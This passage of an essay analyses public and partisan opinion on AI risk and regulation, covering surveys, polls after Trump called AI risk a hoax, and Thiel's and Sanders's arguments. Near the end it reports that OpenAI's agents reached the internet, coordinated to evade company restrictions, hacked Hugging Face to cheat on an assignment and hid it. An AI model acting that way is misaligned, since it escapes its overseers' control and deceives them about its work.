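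The "futures" in the paper's title are the participants' own next choices. How participants felt about AI had no clear association with what they chose, and those who knew more about AI were more likely to leave the dollar. The title might suggest that enthusiasm for AI blinds people to its dangers, which the experiments did not test. The effect also occurred with human predictions. In hypothetical scenarios about matters such as a job interview, 27% of choices followed this pattern when an AI system had made a prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had.

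A mistaken belief about AI's powers is therefore not necessarily wishful. It could also raise or lower p, because someone who overrates AI may fear that it will defeat every safeguard or trust it to keep other AI systems under control.

### Values and benefits in an American survey

Surveys cover a wider range of opinions about AI than these experiments do, but they explain those opinions less well. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in spring 2021, as well as 425 master's students who had just taken a course on AI. The paper calls the students experts, but although most had technical jobs, only about 12% worked directly on AI.

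The researchers measured individualism and egalitarianism with statements adapted from Kahan's worldview scales, and also measured risk aversion and distrust of technology. Their statistical model explained 20% of the variation in the public's support for government regulation of AI with these four values, but only 8% without them.

Individualists tended to support the use of AI, and people who distrusted technology tended to oppose it. Egalitarians and risk-averse people also tended to support AI, which is surprising because they are usually wary of new technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. Another partial explanation may be that some people agree with almost any statement. They would score high on the individualism and egalitarianism scales, where agreeing with any statement raised a person's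 score, and would also say they support AI. This can't explain everything, since people who agreed with statements against technology supported AI less.

The finding most relevant to the choice between the risks of AI and the risks of intervening against it is that people who expected AI to benefit them or society were much more likely to support using it, but hardly differed from others on whether to govern it. Removing the effect of perceived benefit from the model reduced the share of variation it explained only from 20% to 19% for government regulation, and from 23.5% to 22% for "careful management".

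In the decision rule, forgone benefits are part of c, the cost of a measure. People who expect a lot from AI therefore have a reason to oppose measures that would slow it down, but this reason seems to have influenced few of these participants. They may have seen no conflict between wanting AI's benefits and supporting regulation. The question also didn't mention any cost, and a question about a ten-year ban might have had a very different result. Still, convincing the public that AI will cure diseases may increase support for using it without reducing support for regulating it.

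Older and more conservative participants expected less benefit from AI and were less keen on using it, yet they also supported regulation less. If people who dislike regulation always responded by thinking well of AI, conservatives should have viewed it favorably. Instead, many seem to have been wary of both AI and its regulation. This is only weak evidence against solution aversion, because the survey did not measure p, and a person can expect little good from AI and still dismiss the risk of catastrophe.

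On a five-point scale, the students rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did. The gap was 1.29 points for self-driving cars, which fits some writers' suspicion that AI developers persuade themselves that their work is good for the world. But the students rated recommendation systems, which are also very profitable, 0.16 points lower than the public did. The students were also younger, richer and less distrustful of technology than the public, and such people tend to like AI even when they don't work in the industry.

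### What newer surveys show

The American survey was done before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when few people had used a capable AI system. A Taiwanese study published in 2024 is based on an even older survey, from February 2020. Its 502 respondents, mostly graduates, had used everyday AI such as spam filters. The study measured political ideology by their opinions on eight referendum issues, including same-sex marriage and the death penalty.

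More liberal participants saw slightly less risk in AI, but ideology did not clearly predict how much benefit people saw or whether they wanted regulation. Two of the three risk questions were about whether AI would threaten human society or challenge its continuity, which is fairly close to catastrophic risk. Ideology and 14 other characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation in perceived risk.

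*Explaining public preferences for regulating Artificial Intelligence in election campaigns* (Rauchfleisch, Jungherr and Wuttke, 2025) reports surveys of about 1,200 people each in Taiwan and the United States, conducted in early 2024. Left-right political position did not predict support for regulation in either place, but perceived risk did. Each extra point of perceived risk on a seven-point scale went with 0.34 points more support in the United States and 0.50 points more in Taiwan. Each extra point of perceived benefit went with 0.12 points less support in the United States and 0.12 points more in Taiwan. These results roughly match the 2021 finding that benefits matter little to views on governance, though Americans who saw more benefit did show some of the reluctance to regulate that the decision rule would predict.

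The most recent large survey, from December 2025, covered 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, China, India and Germany. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) again found that people who saw AI as risky wanted more regulation, while ideology made no clear difference. When participants chose between pairs of proposals, those that put safety before innovation had a 12-point advantage.

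*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that perceived benefits influenced people's overall feelings about AI more than perceived risks did. So a person's enthusiasm for AI may be a poor guide to whether they want it regulated.

The absence of a left–right split may not last, and averages across seven countries could hide one in a particular country. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that people on the left tend to prefer government oversight, while people on the right tend to prefer self-regulation by industry. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that AI had still not become strongly polarising in advanced democracies. But *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing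 political divisions.

### Why correlations are not enough

None of these correlations shows that people's values distorted their reading of the evidence. An individualist and an egalitarian could agree on every fact, but the individualist may reasonably oppose a regulation that the egalitarian supports because the individualist considers tyranny a greater loss than the egalitarian does. A survey of such people would find that individualism predicts opposition to regulation.

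The direction of causation is also uncertain. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that expecting benefits makes people support the use of AI, but they acknowledged that models with different assumptions could fit the data equally well. Someone who already relies on AI at work might persuade themselves that it is good for society. This motivated reasoning would produce the same correlation as an honest judgment that AI is useful.

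*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a European study, found that support for legal rules depended less on ideology than on whether people thought the EU's current rules were adequate. This may be sensible reasoning, since people who think existing rules are adequate have less reason to want new ones. It could also be motivated reasoning, since people who dislike regulation have a motive to find the existing rules adequate.

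*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats how to distinguish motivated reasoning from other causes of a measured bias as an open question for the whole field. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), which studies AI systems rather than people, recommends examining the steps that lead to a conclusion, because biased and unbiased reasoning can reach the same one. In studies of people, researchers could record which reports participants open and how long they spend looking for flaws in each. They could also look for occasions when people's motives change but the evidence about AI does not, such as when a party leader suddenly takes a side.

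## Party loyalty and American opinion after Trump called AI risk a hoax

One such occasion came on Monday 14 September 2026. Over the weekend, the heads of leading AI companies had called for slower development and government rules. President Donald Trump called their warnings a "HOAX" and claimed that "there is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" (Zapler, 2026, *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*). Nothing about the technology had changed that day. If Republicans then became less worried and nobody else did, loyalty to Trump would be a likely reason.

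Most Republican voters do not seem to have followed Trump in calling AI risk a hoax. After his remark, majorities of them still put safety before innovation and wanted stricter rules. But the polls can rule out only a large effect, and liberals and conservatives had been moving apart before he spoke.

### How a party cue works

A *party cue* is a signal from a party or its leader about what its supporters should think. It can change their opinions only if they hear it, recognise it as their side's position and accept it. They accept it most easily when they have no firm opinion and nobody else they trust disagrees.

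Taking a cue from a party leader can be sensible. Few voters can judge whether an AI system might escape human control, and a president gets briefings that they don't. As with the safety institute's report, how much Trump's remark should lower someone's estimate of p, the chance of an AI catastrophe, depends on how much they trust the source. Grace, a Republican who thinks Trump would seldom call a real danger a hoax, has good reason to lower her estimate a lot.

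Hugh, another Republican, thinks Trump calls most unwelcome news a hoax, so Hugh should hardly change his view of AI risk because Trump called it one. Hugh has some evidence for this. Zapler recalls that Trump dismissed the controversy over the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein as a "Democrat hoax". Stan (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* that on 19 September Trump put the "destruction" of AI on a list of hoaxes that also included Russia, Ukraine and both his impeachments.

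A supporter who believes the remark because it keeps him in step with other Republicans is engaging in identity-protective cognition. Another might not believe it but still give a pollster the loyal answer. An ordinary poll cannot distinguish either of them from Grace, because all three would say that AI is not very dangerous.

A politician's cues can also push opponents toward the opposite view. Democrats who distrust Trump may take a danger more seriously because he dismissed it. The gap between the parties could then grow even if no Republicans changed their minds, so researchers measuring Trump's influence on Republicans have to look at Republicans' answers, not just the gap.

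### The Covid-19 precedent

During the Covid-19 pandemic, too, Americans argued about both a danger and the measures against it. Before the pandemic began, James Druckman and colleagues had measured how much people disliked the other party, so arguments about the virus could not have caused the dislike. They reported in *Affective polarization, local contexts and public opinion in America* (2020) that this dislike strongly predicted people's attitudes to the pandemic and the precautions they took. The link was weaker where the local outbreak was severe, which suggests that people rely less on party when they can see a threat for themselves.

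Flores and colleagues tested the effect of political cues directly in *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies across countries* (2022). Almost 13,000 people in seven countries, including the United States, judged pandemic policies that the researchers attributed to different proposers. Both liberals and conservatives supported a policy more when told that politicians on their own side had proposed it than when told that the other side had. Proposals from experts or from coalitions of both sides won broader support.

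That experiment measured support for policies, not beliefs about how dangerous the virus was, so it is stronger evidence that a cue can turn people against a policy than that it can persuade them there is no threat.

Local evidence weakened partisanship in the pandemic because people could count Covid cases in their own county. There is less such evidence about AI, since a catastrophe can't be observed before it happens. But people can see data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. Trump wrote in August that communities should want data centres unless they wished to end up "backwards and poor". Yet in a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll that Zapler cites, Republicans opposed having one in their community by three to one.

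Prominent people on the right also disagreed about AI, so a Republican who wanted to agree with them could find some on either side. Steve Bannon, an ally of Trump, wanted the federal government to act on AI, as did Senator Bernie Sanders, who was sponsoring a bill to ban superintelligence. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said that data centre companies had dug their own grave. Elon Musk endorsed the call for a slowdown.

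### Opinion before and after the remark

Opinion was already shifting before Trump's remark. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that about half of each party were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. Since 2023, that share had fallen by 9 percentage points among Republicans and risen by 5 among Democrats, for whom it was only 31% in 2021. Republicans may have been responding gradually to a party leader who promoted AI, or may have felt calmer about many things once their party held the White House.

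According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by mid-September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed (45% to 44%). YouGov had finished the 2026 interviews by 15 September, so Trump's remark can explain little of the 17-point gap.

In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) asked 1,330 citizens whether the government had done enough to regulate AI. Three more polls followed around the time of Trump's post. Public First interviewed 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September, some before the post and some after it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the main results. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page set of poll results, covers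 1,007 likely voters questioned on 15–16 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18–21 September.

Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters over the six days ending 5 October. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported the results by party in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC released a separate poll on 8 October, which Fortune described in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

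| Poll | Interviews | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 9–15 June 2025 | more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Annenberg | 17 February–20 March 2026 | government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Politico | 13–15 September | at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 |
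| Politico | 13–15 September | pause development | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September | safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| YouGov | 18–21 September | AI's risks are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 30 September–5 October | stricter government regulation | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| AP-NORC | released 8 October | AI is developing "too fast" | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

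The closest before-and-after comparison is on regulation. In Annenberg's spring poll of citizens, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. In Ipsos's poll of registered voters three weeks after the remark, 61% of Republicans wanted stricter rules. If Republican support for regulation had fallen sharply, the second figure would probably have been lower than the first. But the polls sampled different groups, and their questions are not equivalent, because someone can think the government has done enough so far and still want stricter rules as AI becomes more powerful.

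The partisan gap on the danger itself was 10 points in Politico's poll and 24 in YouGov's a few days later, but the difference is not good evidence that Trump polarised the country, because the two figures use different cutoffs. Politico's includes everyone who saw a moderate risk or worse, while YouGov's includes only people who chose "very serious". The cutoff can change the gap even within one poll. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Harris and Trump voters in the Politico poll were equally likely to call destruction "almost certain", so the 10-point gap falls to zero when only that answer is counted.

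In a YouGov survey from before the remark, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about technology in general, rather than AI specifically, ending the human race. That 9-point gap is close to Politico's, which is another reason to doubt the jump.

*Trump and AI* has the most direct evidence on loyalty, because it asked about the president as well as the technology. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. And 73% put safety first, while 42% thought Trump put innovation first, so at least 15% (73 + 42 − 100) must have preferred safety while believing that Trump did not. However, people give up nothing by choosing "safety" in a survey, and they might choose differently if asked about higher prices or lost jobs.

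A further 42% of Republicans were not sure whether they approved of his AI policy. The poll was taken only a day or two after he made the remark, so many may not have heard of it. The poll is therefore better evidence about Republicans' existing opinions than about how they would respond after weeks of repetition.

National averages also give no sign of a collapse in concern. Quinnipiac University polls found that 55% of Americans in March (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026) and 53% in September (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. These averages are less useful, though, because a rise among Democrats could have offset a fall among Republicans.

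These polls could easily miss a moderate effect. If the share of Republicans who see a serious danger fell from 60% to 55%, pollsters would need to survey about 1,500 Republicans before the remark and another 1,500 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A typical national poll includes a few hundred Republicans. For a fall of 10 points, about 400 each time would be enough, provided the pollster asked the same question both times.

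### The danger or the remedy

In Politico's poll, 17% of respondents called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico described these 63% as thinking there was a "real possibility" of it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that they were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and that Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. Asked about a pause, 48% of all respondents wanted one and 31% preferred to continue because of AI's benefits.

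Among Trump voters, 60% saw at least a moderate risk but only 44% wanted a pause, so at least 16% saw that risk without wanting a pause. By the same subtraction, so did at least 12% of Harris voters. Solution aversion predicts that people who dislike a pause will talk themselves out of believing in the danger, but these people had not. Some may have judged that defeat by a rival was the greater risk, which is one of the harms of intervention that people are supposed to count under the decision rule.

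The percentages still deserve some scepticism. A "moderate" risk of extinction could mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. It is also hard to believe that a sixth of Americans live as though the destruction of humanity were almost certain. Some of these answers probably express dislike of AI more than a considered estimate of the probability.

Support for caution also depends on how much it would slow AI development. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But when it offered several options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. Going by these figures, opposing politicians can truthfully claim either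 that the public overwhelmingly wants caution or that most people don't want a halt.

There is only weak evidence that the parties agree about the danger and disagree only about the remedy. If about a third of Politico's respondents had voted for each candidate, the 10-point gap on danger and the 14-point gap on a pause would each have a margin of error of about 5 points, so either could be the larger. Across the other polls, the parties were as far apart on whether the risks were "very serious" as on whether the government had regulated too little.

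Democrats and Republicans differ more consistently over what they would give up. AP-NORC found that most people in both parties thought it important to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Republicans were more likely to consider economic growth and competition with China very important, while Democrats were more likely to say this about limiting environmental harm. Two voters with the same estimate of AI risk could therefore disagree about a pause because one fears China more, without either of them reasoning badly.

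Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. Republicans are usually more suspicious of regulators than Democrats are, so many people were probably judging whoever was in charge. Doing so is reasonable for a rule that expires next year, but a licensing agency would outlast the president who created it. A person's estimate of q, the added chance of tyranny, should therefore not depend heavily on which party won the last election.

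### Why AI was slow to divide the parties

Neither party had made AI its own issue by the time of Trump's remark. In the Annenberg survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight policy areas tested. In an NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 33% of voters thought both parties were inadequate on AI, and another 24% saw little difference between them. Republicans had a small edge in a September New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*).

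For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied four AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022. In the survey, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. About two-thirds of all the legislators surveyed wanted to start regulating immediately, with no clear difference between the parties.

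Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how to oversee AI. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. They also disagreed about AI's dangers where the technology touched on an existing partisan dispute. Only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 51% of Democrats. On self-driving cars, which were not a partisan issue, the figures were 31% and 28%.

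Only about 2% of the legislators whom the researchers emailed took the survey, including roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With so few respondents, the 6-point gap on social and ethical risks has a margin of error of about 16 points, which is too wide to establish that the parties agreed. The gap on policing is too large to be explained by sampling error.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can set off a partisan fight: how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who campaigns for or against it, and which policy area it falls into.

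How supporters defined the problem mattered for a 2019 Idaho bill on software that assesses whether defendants should go free before trial. They first argued that the software could be racially biased and wanted proof that it was not. After opponents disputed this, the Republican sponsor instead stressed that people should be able to see how the software weighs each factor. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the amended bill unanimously.

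Both principle and commercial interest influenced that vote. A trade group for companies that insure bail helped draft the bill. Those companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which the software makes easier. The group's interest doesn't make its complaint about secret software wrong, but its role in the bill shows that commercial interests can push Republicans towards regulation as well as away from it.

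In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Two years later, legislators proposed going further by making employers report applicants' race to the state if they relied on AI alone to choose people for in-person interviews. A small group of Republicans voted against the proposal, even though it had no means of enforcement.

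Two Colorado bills show how witnesses and policy areas affect whether parties divide over AI. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce testified against a 2021 bill on how insurers use AI, or sought radical changes to it. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported the bill, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. In 2022 the state restricted facial recognition in policing and schools. Although this measure was tougher, some Republicans voted for it. All six academics who testified supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it.

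The two Colorado bills differed in too many other ways to show whether the academics affected the outcome. For instance, the earlier one regulated private companies, while the later one mainly regulated the state. The researchers also studied only bills that became law. This excludes bills that died in partisan fights, so the study probably makes early AI politics look more cooperative than it was.

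The four triggers help to explain the national polls. An AI catastrophe would kill Democrats and Republicans alike, and until recently the parties had no established dispute over it, so voters could worry about it without taking sides. A licensing agency, however, is a strong measure of the kind the parties have fought over for decades. In his post of 19 September, Trump blamed the campaign against AI on the "Radical Left", trying to make the danger itself a partisan issue. Jacobson and colleagues think the period of easy cooperation is already ending. Economic arguments may speed this up, since Borwein and colleagues found that beliefs about AI's economic effects split along political lines.

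Party loyalty had not yet determined voters' views on AI in January 2026. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes a survey of almost 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank. Participants read statements about AI without learning who had made them. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo's call for AI builders to cultivate "moral discernment," and 44% agreed with an attack on AI by the Republican senator Josh Hawley. When David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, was the source, 35% agreed with the call to cut red tape, and 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation.

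The researchers removed the names, so they measured what people thought of the statements without a cue. To measure the effect of a cue, they would have needed a second group that saw the names. In that group, Republicans might have been more likely to agree with Hawley's words, and Democrats less likely.

The same survey included an experiment that did use party labels. Each participant read that either the Republican or the Democratic candidate in their district held a certain position on AI, and said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. One position was support for preemption, a federal law to stop states from regulating AI, which Republican leaders in Congress had twice tried to pass. In the most Republican states, but not in others, Republican-leaning voters said they were less likely to vote for a Republican candidate who supported it.

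So a Republican label did not make the policy acceptable to all Republicans. The institute had campaigned against preemption, and the study gave extra weight to six states, five of them Republican, to get detailed results there. People are also more likely to say they would switch votes than to do it. But because the study randomly assigned parties and positions, it is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated polls.

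### Trump's change of tone, and a clean test

Trump's own message soon became mixed. In his 19 September post, he repeated the hoax claim but also promised an "AI Force" and an official to oversee AI, Stan reports. Around the beginning of October, he said that several large developers had agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits. 商傳媒 notes that the agreements were voluntary and carried no penalty for violations. On 4 October, he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner.

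In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". By then he accepted that AI posed some danger but still rejected the strongest remedies, much like the Trump voters in Politico's poll who saw a risk but did not want a pause. He may have moved towards his voters' views more than they moved towards his, although advisers, security incidents or talks with the companies could also have changed his mind.

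This makes the October polls harder to interpret. Ipsos was still interviewing voters when Trump announced the task force, so some Republicans had heard him call the danger a hoax and then seen him act as if it were real. Loyalty to Trump could have led them to support or oppose stricter rules. If 61% wanted stricter rules, they might have ignored his claim of a hoax or accepted the message sent by the task force.

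Politico's poll offers a rough natural experiment because some interviews took place before Trump's post and others after it. Public First could compare the answers Trump voters gave to the same questions before and after the post. If about a third of the sample voted for Trump, and half of them answered before the post and half after, the comparison would have a good chance of detecting a shift of about 11 points, but not a smaller one. People who answer a survey on its first day may also differ from those who answer on its last.

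A cleaner test would randomly assign Republicans to four groups. One would read nothing, the second would read an unattributed statement that the danger is a hoax, the third would read the same words attributed to Trump, and the fourth would read his statement that he doesn't mind guardrails. Everyone would then estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe before answering any policy questions. The difference between the two hoax groups would measure the effect of Trump's name. If attributing the hoax statement to him lowered estimates and his guardrails statement raised them, Republicans would be following Trump rather than a fixed view about AI.

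Researchers have used Trump's changes of position in this way before. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some participants that Trump supported a conservative policy and others that he supported a liberal one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held. But the study asked about policy, and a voter might defer to a president on the minimum wage but not on whether a technology could kill everyone.

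By December 2026, many participants would already know what Trump had said about AI, including those in the group that read nothing, so the experiment would understate his influence. A pollster that had asked people about AI shortly before 14 September could avoid this problem by interviewing the same people again, particularly if it then also asked whether they had heard the remark.

Researchers should also run an equivalent test on Democrats, and test beliefs about intervention risk. They could tell some Democrats that a leader of their own party had warned that an AI licensing agency would abuse its powers, and tell others that a Republican leader had said so. If the first group then estimated q to be much higher than the second did, Democrats would be relying on party cues too. Some of that reliance could be reasonable trust, as it was for Grace. To find out how much, the researchers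 could add independent evidence that the agency's powers were easy to abuse, and see whether Democrats still dismissed the danger when the warning came from a Republican.

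## Peter Thiel on world government and Bernie Sanders on banning superintelligence

Polls show what people think about AI but not how they reached their opinions, which is clearer when someone argues a case at length in public. The investor Peter Thiel worries more about people trying to stop AI than about AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence before companies lose control of it. Because their arguments lean in opposite directions, readers can check whether they judge one more strictly than the other.

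### Thiel's argument

Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. He explained his view to the economist Tyler Cowen in February 2024, in the *Political Theology* episode of Conversations with Tyler, and more fully that October in an interview for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. He uses the biblical term *Armageddon* for a catastrophe that destroys the world, and *Antichrist* for a tyrant, or a system such as communism, that tries to rule all of it. In secular terms, his argument is roughly as follows.

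1. Since 1945, people have had weapons that could destroy the world, and there is also some truth in fears about engineered diseases and AI.
2. A totalitarian government of the whole world would be at least as frightening.
3. Only a power that reaches everywhere can stop a technology everywhere. To prevent anyone from programming AI, it would have to monitor every keystroke.
4. A world government would have no rival to check it, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee, so power would corrupt it completely.
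5. Nobody would want such a government for its own sake, but people who were frightened enough of a catastrophe might accept it.
6. Holding back technology would also end economic growth. People would then fight over a fixed amount of wealth, which would push societies towards autocracy.
7. People neglect the danger of world government because they see it as the solution to the other dangers.
8. They should therefore worry about both dangers, but more about world government, and look for a way to avoid both.

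Thiel developed the point about fear from two old novels about the Antichrist, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, the Antichrist wins power through hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember, which Thiel considers a plot hole. He thinks a novelist writing after 1945 could easily fill it by having the Antichrist talk constantly about Armageddon. His example of such talk is *One World or None*, a 1946 short film about the atomic bomb.

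Cowen objected that the world seemed more likely to break up than to unite, since it was hard to imagine China taking over India or any single power ruling the Middle East. Thiel replied that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 he too would have expected chaos, but there was little terrorism, and Americans got the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. He added that it had become hard even to keep an illegal Swiss bank account.

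These examples show that a frightened public may accept new state powers, and that governments can enforce rules across borders. They are weaker evidence that fear leads to world government, since the Patriot Act was one country's law and the bank rules came from separate states working together. The film even counts against the theory, because eighty years after it presented a choice between one world and none, there has been neither a world government nor a nuclear war. Thiel may be right that anti-communism held back a world state during the Cold War, but that would mean fear of the bomb was not enough to create one.

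Thiel's claim about keystrokes depends on how much computing power advanced AI needs. As long as the most powerful models need huge data centres, inspectors can monitor buildings, chips and electricity instead of individual programmers. If an ordinary computer could one day do the same work, control would have to be far more intrusive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* already proposes restricting research as well as hardware.

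Thiel also told Cowen that AI seemed to favour concentrated power, and he has worried about its use by communist China. These concerns complicate his conclusion, because the decision rule counts only the added chance of tyranny, q, that a measure brings. Suppose the chance of a world tyranny is 4% if governments halt AI. If the chance without a halt is 3%, the halt adds 1 percentage point. But if uncontrolled AI would raise that 3% to 5%, the halt makes tyranny less likely, and someone who fears tyranny above all could support it for that reason.

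In 2025 and 2026, Thiel extended the argument in private lectures and in two essays for the Christian journal *First Things*. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the second essay portrays the modern Antichrist as a kindly administrator who uses fear of climate change, AI and nuclear war to justify sweeping authority. On this account, climate activists and AI safety researchers are his "legionnaires", sincere but naive people who unknowingly help build the institutions he would need.

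### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Thiel's main example of someone who would accept global control is Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who argued in 2026 that a ban on superintelligence would itself have grave downsides. Thiel told Cowen that Bostrom's earlier proposals involved removing heterodox ideas, setting up an effective world government with effective policing, and controlling computing power worldwide. Thiel thought this sounded "at least as scary as the AI".

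He was referring to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about dangerous inventions in general. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that physicists had found a way to make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Millions of people could then have destroyed a city, and a few would have wanted to.

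Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that some will always be willing to do terrible harm. Bostrom considers restricting technology and changing people's motives, but doubts that either would be enough. Even a very successful programme of moral education would leave a few people who wanted to use the bomb. The more general protections are preventive policing and global governance. In an extreme version of preventive policing, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, which he ironically calls a "freedom tag".

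Thiel is therefore right that Bostrom takes intensive surveillance and global governance seriously as remedies. Thiel's remark about heterodox ideas is less accurate, because Bostrom is concerned about people willing to cause mass destruction, not people with unusual opinions.

Bostrom also describes the dangers that Thiel emphasises. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on others. People who thought everything they did was recorded might become timid and conventional. A world government would end some useful competition between states, and one captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system. Bostrom thinks the case for surveillance and world government grows with the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he does not conclude that the world should build either. He regards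 the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

So the two men agree that both dangers are real, and disagree mainly about how likely each one is. Suppose Anna, from the earlier example, comes to agree with Thiel that a world tyranny would be as bad as an AI catastrophe, and sets both losses at 1,000 units. The measure still prevents 40 units of harm, but it now causes 10 + 1,000q units, so she should support it if q is below 3%. She puts q at 2%, so agreeing with Thiel about how bad tyranny would be doesn't change her verdict.

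Another of Thiel's arguments could change it. He told the Hoover Institution that a world state might fail to stop AI from going wrong. If Anna decided that the measure would remove only 20% of the risk instead of 40%, she would expect it to prevent 20 units of harm, and she should oppose it unless q was below 1%.

### The case for a ban

The tyrant in Benson's novel is a senator from Vermont, and Thiel said in the same interview that this had made him "a little bit nervous about Bernie Sanders". Sanders, who represents Vermont in the Senate, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas.

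*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, begins the case for a ban by citing acknowledgments from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. At OpenAI, more than 1,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents hacked the firm Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment and tried to hide their cheating.

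Sanders argues that if companies cannot control the systems they have, it is irresponsible to let them build more powerful ones. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic.

The sponsors do not trust the companies to stop themselves. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt or delay work if their technology became too dangerous, and the announcement accuses them of racing ahead instead. Casar complained that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". Sanders also argues that the public, not a few "Big Tech oligarchs", should decide humanity's future.

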